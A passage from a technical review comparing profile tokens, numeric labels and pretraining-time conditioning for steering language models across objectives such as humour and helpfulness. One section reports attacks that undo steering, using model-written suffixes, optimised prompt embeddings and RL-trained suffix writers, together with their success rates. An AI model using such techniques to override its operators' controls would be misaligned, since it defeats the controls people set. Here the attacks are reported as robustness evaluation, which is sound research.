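Each utility is highest under its own token, which is what binding should achieve. But under the even token, Ben's utility is higher than the even one (0.65 against 0.60), so the model would fail a test like UC-MOA's. The informative comparison is between values of the same utility under different tokens, down each column.

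The published result is still some evidence that the model ties the token to the profile. If the model ignored its tokens, one of the ten utilities would come out highest anyway, but it would match a randomly picked index only one time in ten. This argument depends on Cheng and colleagues having picked index 8 before they saw any scores, and they don't explain the choice in the paper.

UC-MOA's Pareto fronts give better evidence that the tokens affect the model's output. Only the token varies from one point on a front to the next, so if the tokens had no effect, all the points would fall in nearly the same place. But a front doesn't show whether each token produces output that matches its own profile. If Ada's and Ben's tokens had swapped meanings, the same points would appear on the plot.

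Two further measures in the paper have the same limitation. For each of 100 randomly drawn preferences, they compute

max_j u(p_i, π_j),

the best score u that any of the model's policies π_j achieves for preference p_i. (A policy here is the way the model responds under one token.) Since the measure picks the best policy afterwards, it doesn't matter which token produced it. A full grid of ten tokens by ten utilities would have settled the question. It would have required no new training, and the responses behind the fronts could have supplied part of it.

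The symbols UC-MOA uses for its indices may make it harder for the model to tie each token to its profile. The paper describes training with a numeral such as 5 after a marker, but its worked example writes utility 2 as "c", and its consistency test appears to write utility 8 as "i", the ninth letter. A pretrained model may treat 7 and 8 as similar, but the order of the functions in UC-MOA's library is arbitrary, so utilities 7 and 8 could represent opposite preferences. Letters have an order too, and "a" and "i" are also English words. With thousands of examples per label, fine-tuning can probably overcome these associations. Retraining with shuffled indices would show whether they matter.

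### What the optimality theorem assumes

Cheng and colleagues also build on a theorem by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. By this theorem, the policy with the highest expected utility under any strictly increasing utility function is distributionally Pareto-optimal, which extends Pareto optimality from average rewards to the whole distribution of rewards that a policy produces. This matters to a user who would accept a slightly lower average reward in exchange for fewer very bad answers.

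To apply the theorem to UC-MOA, one has to assume that each token already yields the best policy for its utility function:

π(· | x, token i) maximises E[ĝ_i(z)],

where z is the reward vector of a response and ĝ_i is the i-th utility function. The conclusion then follows quickly. If some other policy had a better distribution of rewards, it would also have a higher expected value under every strictly increasing utility function. That includes ĝ_i, so the first policy could not have been the best one for ĝ_i.

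This reasoning can't show that binding occurs, because its assumption already includes binding. A model that ignored its tokens would have one policy for all ten functions. That policy would be unlikely to maximise ten different utilities, and the theorem would not apply to any it failed to maximise.

The assumption is also much stronger than the token being tied to the profile. Ben's token would be tied to his profile if it just made the answers more helpful and less jokey, but the theorem requires the most useful answers the model could give him. UC-MOA's training doesn't aim directly at that maximum, since the labelled responses include mediocre ones.

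### Conditioning during pretraining

Fine-tuning introduces a control token to a model that has already learned to predict text without it. *Steerable by Design* tests supplying control signals throughout pretraining instead. Its main model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of educational web text, repeated nearly ten times.

The control signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles. The researchers started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B, then discarded unreliable ones and merged similar ones, which left 844 "conditioning units". Each unit has its own token, separate from the text vocabulary. The tokens' starting embeddings are random projections of the features' directions in Gemma, so they carry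 some information about which units are related, unlike the embeddings of ordinary new tokens.

Training then works as follows:

1. A program cuts each document into segments of about 256 tokens and records which units are active in each segment.
2. An encoder, a network separate from the one that writes text, receives a sample of the active units and a sample of the inactive ones, usually about a dozen of each.
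3. The text-writing network, or decoder, predicts the segment from the preceding text and the encoder's output. It can read the encoder's output but can't alter it.
4. The decoder also learns to predict which units will be active in the next segment. When nobody is steering, it uses these predictions as its own control signal.

The paper uses information theory to explain why this teaches the model to use the signal. Let C be the preceding text, Y the next segment and F the signal. An ordinary model's average loss can't fall below H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the next segment given the preceding text. If the model also receives the signal, its loss can fall to H(Y | C, F). The difference, I(Y; F | C), corresponds to the bits saved in the wine example, and it is large only if the signal adds information about the next segment that the preceding text lacks.

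To increase it, the researchers cut documents at 15 per cent of segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. An article about stain removal might switch to volcanoes, and only the signal would indicate the change. They also renewed the signal at every segment, so that it stayed useful after the opening words.

The same concern shaped the fine-tuning data. The researchers had a language model rewrite replies around assigned concepts, then compared the 32 strongest features of pairs of replies to the same question. When the assigned concepts differed, replies by GPT-4.1-mini shared 18.5 per cent of these features, and replies by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna shared 28.0 per cent. The researchers chose the older model because its replies differed more, which gave the control channel more to learn from. The rewriting produced 361,018 steered conversations.

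### Steering scores

The evaluation used 100 concepts absent from MANCELLE-3B's training, with ten instructions each. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. In a sample of 150 replies, its scores for presence of the concept exactly matched those of human raters 60 per cent of the time. The human raters matched each other 54 per cent of the time, so small differences in the scores mean little.

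The comparison models are versions of Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on MANCELLE-3B's ordinary conversations. Two of them were then fine-tuned on the steered conversations as well. One had prompts with an instruction naming the concept in words. The other had prompts with the concept written as a SteerLM-style list of up to four conditioning units, each with a short verbal name and a level from 0 to 10.

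| Model and signal | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, concept in words, no steered training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, concept in words, steered training | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia, list of units, steered training | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| MANCELLE-3B, units chosen from a description | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| MANCELLE-3B, units computed from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

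The first two rows are good evidence that fine-tuning can bind a label to a behaviour. Both models received the same instructions in the test, and they differed only in the steered training. The evaluation also covers 100 different concepts, which avoids the weakness in UC-MOA's test. The average concept score without steering was about 0.28, so a few concepts that happen to appear in every reply can't explain a score of 1.61.

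Naming the concept in words worked much better than listing units (1.61 against 1.13), but this doesn't show that words bind better than other labels. The list also used words, and it may have described the concept less well. During training, a program kept only the units that the reply had activated more strongly than an unsteered reply to the same question did. At test time there was no reply to compare, so the program used the four units whose descriptions best matched the concept. The worded instructions followed the same template in training and testing, which the paper acknowledges was an advantage.

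The third and fourth rows support this explanation. MANCELLE-3B scored 1.10 when its units also came from matching descriptions, about the same as Pythia with the list. Its score rose to 1.31 when the researchers computed the units from 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The quality of the units therefore seems to have limited both models. For this kind of signal, conditioning during pretraining brought no visible gain in ordinary steering. The comparison is rough because the models differ in much more than when they first saw a control signal.

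MANCELLE-3B's steering also has an adjustable strength, and the scores above come from the setting with the strongest effect. With units computed from examples, the concept score was 0.27 at strength 0 and 0.29 at strength 2. It then rose to 0.37 at strength 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6, the highest strength tested. The signal clearly changes the text, but it gives users poor control over how much, because raising the strength from 0 to 2, a third of its range, has almost no noticeable effect.

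### Whether the link survives opposing text

Conditioning during pretraining mattered more under attacks meant to undo the steering. In one attack, a language model added a suffix to the user's instruction, such as a request to avoid certain topics, and revised it up to eight times to lower the concept score. In the other, the attacker added four artificial embeddings to the prompt and optimised them directly. Both attacks covered 50 concepts.

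| Model and signal | Before and after written suffixes | Before and after optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, concept in words, steered training | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
| Pythia, list of units, steered training | 1.26 → 0.92 | 1.23 → 0.44 |
| MANCELLE-3B, units computed from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.30 → 1.06 |

The Pythia model with the concept in words kept the highest score against written suffixes, though it lost more than MANCELLE-3B did. Optimised embeddings cut the concept score by about two thirds for both Pythia models and by less than a fifth for MANCELLE-3B. A third attack used reinforcement learning to train a model to write suffixes, and it broke the steering for 21 of 47 concepts named in words and 11 of 33 given as lists, compared with 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B.

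Fine-tuning taught Pythia to follow the label, but other text in the prompt could weaken the effect. Ordinary conversation is far milder than an optimised attack, so Ada's token may still work after a few serious messages. MANCELLE-3B lost most of its steering when the attacker could also write vectors directly into the model's layers.

The results don't distinguish the effect of early training from that of the separate encoder, since MANCELLE-3B has both and the Pythia models have neither. The method also takes a lot of computing for someone who only wants to add ten profile tokens to an existing model. It requires a new pretraining run, and the researchers estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining.

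## Direct comparisons of tokens and numbers

Cheng and colleagues argue that models misread numeric scores. They compare a profile token directly with RiC, which conditions on such scores. Yang and colleagues, who developed RiC, argue that a short list of levels, such as SteerLM's, may stop a model from generalising to higher rewards, but they didn't include SteerLM among their baselines. Tokens and numbers can also be compared on length control, which has a single objective that a program can measure exactly.

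### The Pareto fronts of UC-MOA and RiC

Cheng and colleagues trained UC-MOA and RiC from Llama-2 7B on the two text tasks Yang and colleagues had used. They tested three pairs of objectives in dialogue (harmlessness and helpfulness, humour and helpfulness, and harmlessness and humour) and three in summarisation. They report that UC-MOA's front lay outside those of RiC and Rewarded Soups on all six pairs.

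The appendix to the UC-MOA paper, which covers four of the pairs, is worded more cautiously. It describes RiC's performance as strong and reports that UC-MOA beats it "in several regions of the objective space", so the two fronts presumably lie close together or overlap elsewhere.

Each point on a front is an average over test prompts. If there are 2,000 prompts, as in RiC's own evaluation, and scores have a standard deviation of one, the sampling error of each average is only about 0.02. The larger unknown is how far a whole front would move if the researchers retrained the same system. Cheng and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so where the fronts are close together, their order could be due to chance.

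One of the six pairs is also an odd test of trade-offs because it may pair two measures of how much people like a summary. Cheng and colleagues call one of the scores "hallucinated", but their plots and list of reward models suggest that it comes from a general preference model, the same one RiC uses for its second preference score. RiC struggled when objectives rose and fell together, as these two may well do.

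The result also depends on how well Cheng and colleagues ran RiC. Their list of training settings doesn't include two choices that matter:

- The rule that converts weights into target rewards. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the linear rule did worse than the alternatives.
- The number of rounds of self-generated data. Yang and colleagues used these rounds for only one pair of objectives per text task. If Cheng and colleagues followed that recipe, UC-MOA with two rounds faced RiC with none on four of the six pairs.

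The second choice could change the outcome. When Cheng and colleagues removed the rounds from UC-MOA, its front got worse on every pair.

For harmlessness against humour, they also report two summary scores:

| Measure | UC-MOA | Rewarded Soups | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 0.718 | 0.674 | 0.564 |
| Variance objective | 0.516 | 0.163 | 0.066 |

The constraint satisfaction test uses 100 random sets of requirements, each setting minimum values for weighted sums of the rewards. The score is the share of responses that meet a set's requirements under the best label or setting for that set. UC-MOA averaged 72 per cent and RiC 56 per cent. Rewarded Soups, which has no label in its prompt, also beat RiC by 11 points, so a system without tokens achieved most of UC-MOA's 16-point lead.

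The variance objective is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In the main text, it rewards higher average scores and more variation between responses, but in the appendix, variation has a negative weight. UC-MOA's 0.516 could therefore mean that its responses vary a lot or a little.

### Where the saving in computing time came from

UC-MOA also took less computing time. Cheng and colleagues give these GPU hours, all on A100 processors:

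| Method | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| RiC | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA, initial training only | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| UC-MOA, one round of self-generated data | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| UC-MOA, two rounds | 11.3 | 2.8 |

With two rounds, UC-MOA needed 44 per cent less time than RiC on dialogue and 51 per cent less on summarisation. UC-MOA's shorter label can't explain the difference, because RiC's markers and scores add only perhaps twenty tokens to a prompt and UC-MOA's marker and index add several, while a dialogue and its response can run to hundreds.

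The rounds of self-generated data are a more likely source. On dialogue, each of UC-MOA's rounds took 1.2 hours, or 13 per cent as long as its initial training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each of RiC's rounds took 49.6 hours, or 92 per cent as long as the initial training. Those experiments ran on older V100 processors, so only the proportions are roughly comparable across the papers.

Generating and scoring new responses probably took most of the time in one of RiC's rounds. The initial 20,000 training steps took 54.0 hours, so the 4,000 steps in a round should take about 10.8 hours, which leaves about 39 hours for 20,000 responses. Cheng and colleagues list 1,000 samples for UC-MOA's generation stage, which would take about two hours at the same speed.

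Cheng and colleagues don't report how many samples they used for RiC, but their timings allow a rough estimate. RiC's initial training is the same kind of supervised fine-tuning as UC-MOA's. If it took equally long, and RiC then ran two rounds in the same proportions as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the totals would be 25.2 hours on dialogue and 5.7 on summarisation, compared with the reported 20.3 and 5.7. RiC's rounds were therefore probably about the original size, at least on the pairs that Cheng and colleagues timed, and UC-MOA's were much smaller.

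If that is right, the saving came mainly from generating less data, and UC-MOA has the advantage of reaching its front with fewer new responses than RiC. Tokens might be why UC-MOA needed fewer, since it has only about ten labels to learn and RiC has thousands. Running RiC with 1,000 samples per round instead of 20,000 would show whether it needs the extra samples.

### What differs besides the label

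The two systems differ in much more than notation. The table uses the settings that Yang and colleagues reported for RiC, but Cheng and colleagues may have changed them for their baseline.

| | RiC | UC-MOA |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One score per objective | One index for the whole profile |
| What the label records | How well the response scores | Which utility function ranks it highest |
| Possible labels, two objectives | 6,561 | About 10 |
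| From a user's weights to a label | The rule for p = ∞ | A linear rule, then the highest raw utility |
| New responses per round | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Request while generating them | The maximum on all objectives but one | Not specified |
| Batch size on dialogue | 8 | 16 |

A RiC label carries much more information about a response than one of ten indices does. If two scores are independent and normally distributed, writing each to one decimal place conveys about 10.7 bits in total, while the index conveys at most 3.3 bits.

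The index also omits how good the response is, and this limits what the initial training can achieve. Let p_j be the share of training responses with token j, and z a response's reward vector. Whatever the utility functions are,

Σ p_j E[z | token j] = E[z].

The average rewards under each token, weighted by how common the token is, must equal the average for the whole dataset. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly could therefore give Ada funnier answers and Ben more helpful ones, but its tokens could not all score above the dataset's average on both objectives.

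Suppose the library has only two reward functions, humour and helpfulness, whose scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. Responses with the humour token average 0.56 for humour and −0.56 for helpfulness, and the averages are reversed for the helpfulness token. Midway between these two results, both scores are zero, which is the average for all responses. Under RiC, a user could request 1.0 on both scores. A model that reproduced the training data perfectly would give a response with those scores, because the training responses labelled 1.0 on both have those scores.

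UC-MOA can exceed this limit by filtering its self-generated responses, since discarding the poor ones raises the average reward of the rest. This fits the finding that its front was weakest without those filtering rounds. Real models also don't reproduce their training data exactly. For example, Cheng and colleagues' sampling settings exclude the least likely words, which can shift the average rewards.

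A profile token therefore starts at a disadvantage, and UC-MOA's reported lead needs explanation. The model may have followed RiC's numbers poorly, as Cheng and colleagues believe. The filtered rounds may have worked unusually well, or RiC may have run with unfavourable settings. The fronts alone can't show which of these happened.

Cheng and colleagues replaced UC-MOA's learned utility functions with linear ones and kept the tokens. The Pareto front got worse on all six pairs, so part of UC-MOA's advantage over RiC may come from the learned functions rather than the tokens.

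In their discussion, Cheng and colleagues compare the linear version only with the full one, not with RiC. The test therefore doesn't show whether UC-MOA needs the learned functions to beat RiC. It would need them if the linear version fell behind RiC, but not if the linear version also beat RiC.

The other is how they chose the linear functions. They describe drawing the weights evenly from the unit circle. Taken literally, this would give three quarters of the functions at least one negative weight, so a response could rank higher for being less helpful. They probably meant only the quarter of the circle where both weights are positive, since they require utility functions to increase with every reward. But if the code used the whole circle, the linear version was at a serious disadvantage.

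The opposite test would keep the learned functions and replace the tokens. For each index, a program could average the reward vectors of the training responses that share it, then write that average into the prompt in place of the index. The label "c", for example, might become "humour 0.4, helpfulness −0.3". The responses and their grouping would stay the same, so any change in the front would come from the notation. Based on Cheng and colleagues' figures, one run would take about 11 GPU hours on dialogue.

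### The user study

The fronts depend on reward models, which can be wrong, so human judgements could add evidence. The later version of the UC-MOA paper includes a user study in which 12 raters judged responses to five prompts, and UC-MOA received 46 of the 60 votes.

All 12 raters judged the same five sets of responses, so their votes are not independent. A result this good would have a chance of about one in 47,000 if every vote were an independent coin toss, but that figure overstates the evidence. If one response to a prompt is plainly better, most raters will choose it. The 46 votes could, for example, consist of 11 on each of four prompts and two on the fifth. The study would then amount to four wins out of five, and a fair coin has a 19 per cent chance of coming up heads at least four times in five tosses. Individual raters may also have consistent tastes, such as a liking for short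 answers, that affect all five of their votes.

More raters would not solve this problem. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' votes on the same prompt, 60 votes carry about as much information as

60 / (1 + 11ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, that is 14 votes. Fifty prompts with a few raters each would have been far more informative than five prompts with 12.

The prompts asked for humour, so a model could give a funny answer without using its token. The instructions printed for the raters also differ from the criterion that Cheng and colleagues state, so it is unclear what the votes measured.

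The study compares finished systems, so it can't show whether changing the token changes the response. A study of that question would give the model the same prompt under two different tokens, using prompts that don't mention humour, such as the one about the wine stain. Raters would then pick the funnier response without knowing which token produced each one.

### Length tokens against length instructions

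Length control avoids several of these complications because it has only one objective, a program can count the words, and the user's request is already a number. *Ruler* (2024) compares nine length tokens with lengths stated in ordinary instructions.

The nine tokens are new vocabulary entries that stand for lengths of 10, 30, 50, 80, 150, 300, 500, 700 and more than 800 words. To build the training data, a program counts the words in existing answers and keeps the answers that are close to one of these lengths. For example, an answer with 25 to 34 words gets the token for 30.

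The token goes at the start of the answer, whereas RiC's label goes in the prompt, and the model learns to predict the token along with the text that follows. If a user requests a length, a program inserts the matching token and the model continues from there. Otherwise, the model predicts the token itself.

The researchers trained six base models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 121,229 answers. They used 2,000 test questions to compare each with the chat version of the same model, which received a sentence stating the required number of words. For targets up to 80 words, an answer counted as a precise match if it was within 10 words of the target, with a wider tolerance for longer targets.

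With tokens, the share of precise matches rose for every model, by 28 percentage points on average. Llama-3-8B had the best result, up from 29 to 56 per cent. The researchers conclude that tokens control length better than prompts do.

However, the models with tokens had trained on answers sorted by length, while the researchers had given the chat models no such training. The numeric baseline therefore lacked the step that RiC depends on. The researchers themselves attribute the improvement to what the models learned during fine-tuning.

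This kind of training also helps models follow numbers. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, it more than halved Qwen3-8B's average error. Their models, questions and measure of error differ from those in *Ruler*, so comparing the two gains doesn't show which notation is better. But the baseline in *Ruler* could have been much stronger.

The researchers also fine-tuned ordinary versions of the six base models, without length tokens, but report only their scores on general benchmarks. Giving these models the length test would have shown how much the new training data helped without any length label. Repeating the test with the word count written in their prompts as a number would have shown whether it matters if the length is given as a token or a number. On the general benchmarks, most differences between the ordinary versions and those with tokens were small. The largest was on TruthfulQA,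 which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yi-1.5-6B scored 55.3 on it without tokens and 49.9 with them.

#### Evidence that the tokens work

The length tokens clearly have an effect, even though the comparison with numbers is uneven. In another test, the researchers requested all nine lengths for each of 200 difficult questions. This time they counted an answer as a match if its length fell in the right one of nine bands, such as 21 to 40 words for a target of 30.

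The nine bands cover every possible length without overlapping, so a model that ignored the requested length and wrote the same answer each time would match one target in nine, or 11.1 per cent. Mistral's chat version matched 10.9 per cent, about the rate expected if the number in the prompt had no effect. The other chat models matched between 22 and 36 per cent, and the models with control tokens matched between 55 and 69 per cent.

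This test varies the label and keeps the question fixed, which UC-MOA's consistency test did not do. It gives good evidence of binding for a simple attribute, though a token for a length of 30 words is easier to learn than one for a trade-off between humour and helpfulness.

The table averages the six models' results for seven of the nine targets.

| Target (words) | Training answers | Chat models, number in prompt | Models with length tokens |
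|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 19% | 71% |
| 50 | 20,000 | 11% | 63% |
| 150 | 20,000 | 29% | 80% |
| 300 | 10,333 | 60% | 78% |
| 500 | 2,317 | 37% | 44% |
| 700 | 497 | 17% | 19% |
| Over 800 | 8,082 | 15% | 47% |

The tokens' advantage was small at 500 words and almost disappeared at 700, the two lengths with the fewest training answers. At 700 words, Llama, Yi and Qwen did worse with the token than their chat versions did with the number. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of training examples.

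The chat models' best result, 60 per cent at the 300-word target, doesn't show good control either. The band for that target runs from 201 to 400 words, and many ordinary answers to difficult questions are probably that long.

Stronger models followed numbers better without any special tokens. On the 2,000-question test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo reached 62 and 61 per cent precise matches, more than any of the six models with tokens. Llama 3's chat version improved from 29 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 47 per cent at 70 billion, although both sizes have the same vocabulary and so should split numbers in the same way.

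When the target was 300 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers fell between 201 and 400 words on 89 per cent of questions, but within 20 words of the target on only 24 per cent. This suggests that the model could interpret the target roughly but could not track its word count accurately while writing. A different label in the prompt would not help much with tracking.

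## Profiles between and beyond the trained ones

Someone who wants a 220-word answer from one of *Ruler*'s models must choose between the token for 150 words and the token for 300. Profile tokens have the same limitation. If a model has tokens for Ada's weights, even weights and Ben's weights, a user who puts 0.35 on humour gets one of those three profiles. Adding a fourth token doesn't help until the model has trained on responses labelled with it.

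A numeric label such as 0.35 reuses familiar digits, but a model trained only on 0.3 and 0.4 might ignore the 5. Only tests on labels absent from training can show whether it does.

### How the number of profiles grows

With d objectives and weights in tenths, the number of possible profiles is

(d + 9)! / (10! (d − 1)!).

The table shows how many examples each label would get if 160,000 responses were spread evenly over the labels. The level tokens have five levels per objective.

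| Objectives | Profile tokens | Examples per profile token | Level tokens | Examples per level token | Examples per combination of levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 14,545 | 10 | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 66 | 2,424 | 15 | 32,000 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 286 | 559 | 20 | 32,000 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 160 | 25 | 32,000 | 51 |

With five objectives, each profile token has about 160 examples if responses are spread evenly, fewer than the 200 or so needed to distinguish a profile with 55 per cent jokes from one with 45 per cent. Some profiles may have even fewer examples, since rules such as UC-MOA's can assign far more responses to some profiles than to others.

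Each level token has many training examples because every response carries one level token for each objective. But a combination of five levels has only 51 examples on average, and if the objectives conflict, some combinations will have none. Level tokens therefore avoid the growth only if the model can follow combinations that were rare or absent in training.

The number of profiles falls sharply if each user cares about only a few objectives. With five objectives, 95 of the 1,001 profiles put weight on only one or two.

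### What a user loses by taking the nearest profile

Many of those profiles may also be redundant. Among the five answers to the wine question, the plain instructions have the highest weighted sum when the weight on humour is below 0.39. The answer with jokes throughout scores highest between 0.39 and 0.63, and the tie-dye joke scores highest above that. Eleven profile tokens, with humour weights spaced a tenth apart, would therefore select only three different answers, and three well-chosen tokens would cover every set of weights.

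*Many Preferences, Few Policies*, by Kim and colleagues, turns this observation into a theorem about policies, meaning models or ways of responding. Let J_w(π) be the weighted sum of policy π's average rewards, minus its regularisation term. Suppose two sets of weights, v and w, differ by at most η on any objective. Switching from one to the other changes a policy's score by at most ηR, where R is the largest total that any policy's average rewards can reach, ignoring their signs. If π_v and π_w are the best policies for the two sets, then

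J_v(π_w) ≥ J_w(π_w) − ηR ≥ J_w(π_v) − ηR ≥ J_v(π_v) − 2ηR.

A user with weights v who gets the policy for w loses at most 2ηR, but the actual loss can be much smaller. In the wine example R is 2.8, so the user with a weight of 0.35 on humour could lose up to 0.28 by taking the profile for 0.4. That profile selects the answer with jokes throughout, which scores 0.535 for this user, while the plain instructions score 0.63, so the loss is 0.095. With the profile for 0.3, the loss would be zero.

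Kim and colleagues use a grid of weights with finer spacing where weights are small, because a shift from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles an objective's importance. Given tolerances μ and α between 0 and 1, their algorithm, PALM, returns a set P of policies. For every set of weights v, at least one policy in P satisfies

J_v(π) ≥ (1 − ε) J_v(π_v) − δ,

where ε is at most 2μ and δ is at most 3dαR + 2μF. F is the largest value of the regularisation term. The size of the set is at most

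d (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1).

The theorem assumes that users' preferences are weighted sums and that some training procedure can find the best policy for any weights. If the procedure is imperfect, its error adds to the total. The percentage part of the guarantee also requires the best achievable score to be zero or higher.

The bound is far too loose to show that ten tokens are enough. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, it allows 1,109 policies for two objectives, about 923,000 for three and 473 billion for five. Kim and colleagues prove a bound that grows much more slowly as objectives are added, for users who each care about only a few of them.

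The experiments are more encouraging. PALM trains a new policy only where it can't certify that an existing one is good enough, then discards redundant policies. The table describes the largest set reported for each task.

| Task | Objectives | Weights in the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
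| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

PALM's sets of policies generally had a smaller worst-case loss than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. PALM had an advantage, however, because it obtained more policies than it kept, while the other sets included every policy obtained for them. Replacing PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one, while keeping its search and pruning, generally made the results worse, so the choice of grid also mattered.

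The researchers built the HelpSteer set of policies using four objectives picked from 19 correlated ones. When they tested the same policies on weights over all 19, the losses grew only moderately.

Spacing the weights evenly can waste a token. In one example, the policy for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave nearly the same response to "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" as a policy with all the weight on one objective. The weights PALM selected, 0.70 and 0.30, gave a response that differed from those at both extremes.

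A developer could train one model with a profile token for each policy in such a set. The guarantee would carry over only if each token produced a nearly optimal policy for its weights, which Kim and colleagues didn't test. They fine-tuned separate models for two of the tasks, and for the other two they combined models during text generation.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to users whose preferences aren't weighted sums. Someone who wants the funniest answer with a helpfulness of at least 0.6 should get the one with a single pun, which scores 0.0 on humour. That answer isn't among the three that cover all weights, so this user would have to take the plain instructions, which score −0.8 on humour.

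### How many utility functions UC-MOA needed

UC-MOA can represent such a user because its utility functions needn't be linear. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of functions in their library on all six pairs of objectives. Five functions gave a slightly worse Pareto front than ten and covered a narrower range of trade-offs. Going from ten to 15 made no substantial difference, and they conclude that about ten are enough.

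This supports using a short list of tokens for two objectives, but not for three or more. With two objectives, ten evenly spaced sets of weights are one ninth apart. The same spacing requires 55 sets for three objectives and 715 for five. UC-MOA's functions aren't weights, so these counts are only a rough guide to how its library would have to grow. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that training the library takes more resources as the number of functions and objectives increases.

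The library of 15 may also have had too little data to show its value. If each round of self-generated data had 1,000 responses whatever the size of the library, 15 tokens would get about 67 each before filtering, compared with 100 for ten tokens. And a front shows which outcomes the tokens can produce between them, not how well they suit a user whose utility function isn't in the library. To measure that, a researcher could draw new utility functions, pick the nearest token for each and compute how much utility the user loses. (The finding by Lu and colleagues that more quantiles helped Quark concerns levels of a single reward, not profiles.)

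### Weights between the trained ones

He and colleagues tested whether numeric labels work between the trained values. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), writes each weight after a short marker and puts these labels in front of the prompt. They trained it on eleven pairs of weights in tenths. For a pair p, MOC maximises

c₁ Σ p_i J_i − c₂ max(0, MSE(E[R], p) − φ).

J_i is the usual reinforcement learning objective for reward i, and E[R] is the average reward vector. MSE is the mean squared error, and φ is a tolerance of 0.1. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to one. The algorithm resets them during training to find updates that improve both terms.

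The first term uses the numbers as preference weights, but the second uses them as target rewards. He and colleagues rescale rewards for this comparison:

r′ = (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1.

Taken literally, this gives an average response a score of 1 on every objective. A label of 0.5 for each of two objectives would then set a target one standard deviation below average on both. The first term pushes the rewards upwards, and MOC's final scores were high, so the odd target did no obvious harm.

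For the objective weights used in training, the researchers measured hypervolume (the area enclosed by the front), spread (the average distance between outcomes) and order. To measure order, they computed the direction of each outcome from (−2, −2) and used Kendall's tau to check whether a higher weight on one objective always turned the outcome further towards it. The table averages the results for two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, both on Llama-2 7B.

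| Measure | MOC | RiC | Separate reinforcement learning | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 12.20 | 7.97 | 7.91 | 7.50 |
| Spread | 1.52 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Order (tau) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The paper claims that MOC significantly outperforms all the baselines on order, but separate reinforcement learning also scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. The latter score is less impressive because it covers five sets of weights instead of eleven. With Qwen2.5 in place of Llama-2, MOC's tau on harmlessness against helpfulness was 0.96, meaning one of the 55 pairs of weight sets was in the wrong order.

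For the test on new weights, He and colleagues drew four random groups of values in hundredths, such as 0.37. They gave each group to MOC and RiC:

| Objectives | Measure | MOC, four groups | RiC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 17.0, 19.7, 17.4, 19.0 | 16.7, 16.3, 16.3, 16.6 |
| Humour, helpfulness | Order (tau) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Hypervolume | 15.0, 14.1, 13.3, 15.6 | 9.5, 10.4, 9.3, 9.7 |
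| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Order (tau) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |

MOC did better on hypervolume in every group and made no ordering errors. But RiC's average tau was 0.85, the same as in the first test, so its ordering was no worse on the new weights.

The new weights were an easier test for RiC, because its labels contain target rewards. Yang and colleagues' conversion rule turns a weight of 0.37 on humour into a target of 1.9. If humour scores are normally distributed, about a thousand of the 160,000 training responses are labelled with that number. For MOC, "0.37" was a new label, with one more digit than any it had trained on.

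A model that ignored the second digit would treat 0.37 as 0.3 but could still rank widely spaced weights correctly. The tau values suggest that each group contained five sets of weights. If these were independent random draws, about 70 per cent of groups would have at least two weights in the same tenth, such as 0.31 and 0.37, and a model that ignored the second digit could order those correctly only by chance. MOC's perfect scores are therefore fairly good evidence that it used the second digit, though confirming this would require the weights in each group.

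That advantage of numeric labels may be small. Eleven profile tokens would give 0.41 and 0.44 the same label, but no requested weight would be more than 0.05 from a trained one. He and colleagues didn't include such a model. Their comparison with RiC also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because MOC used reinforcement learning and RiC used supervised fine-tuning. Training MOC with eleven tokens and rounding each new weight to the nearest tenth would measure the benefit of the second decimal place.

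### Requests for more than the data contain

Some users want a profile beyond the trained ones, such as an answer funnier than almost anything in the data. Yang and colleagues warn that a short list of levels "may limit" extrapolation to these higher rewards. With RiC, a user can write 4.0 even if no training response scored that high, whereas level tokens don't allow a request above the top level.

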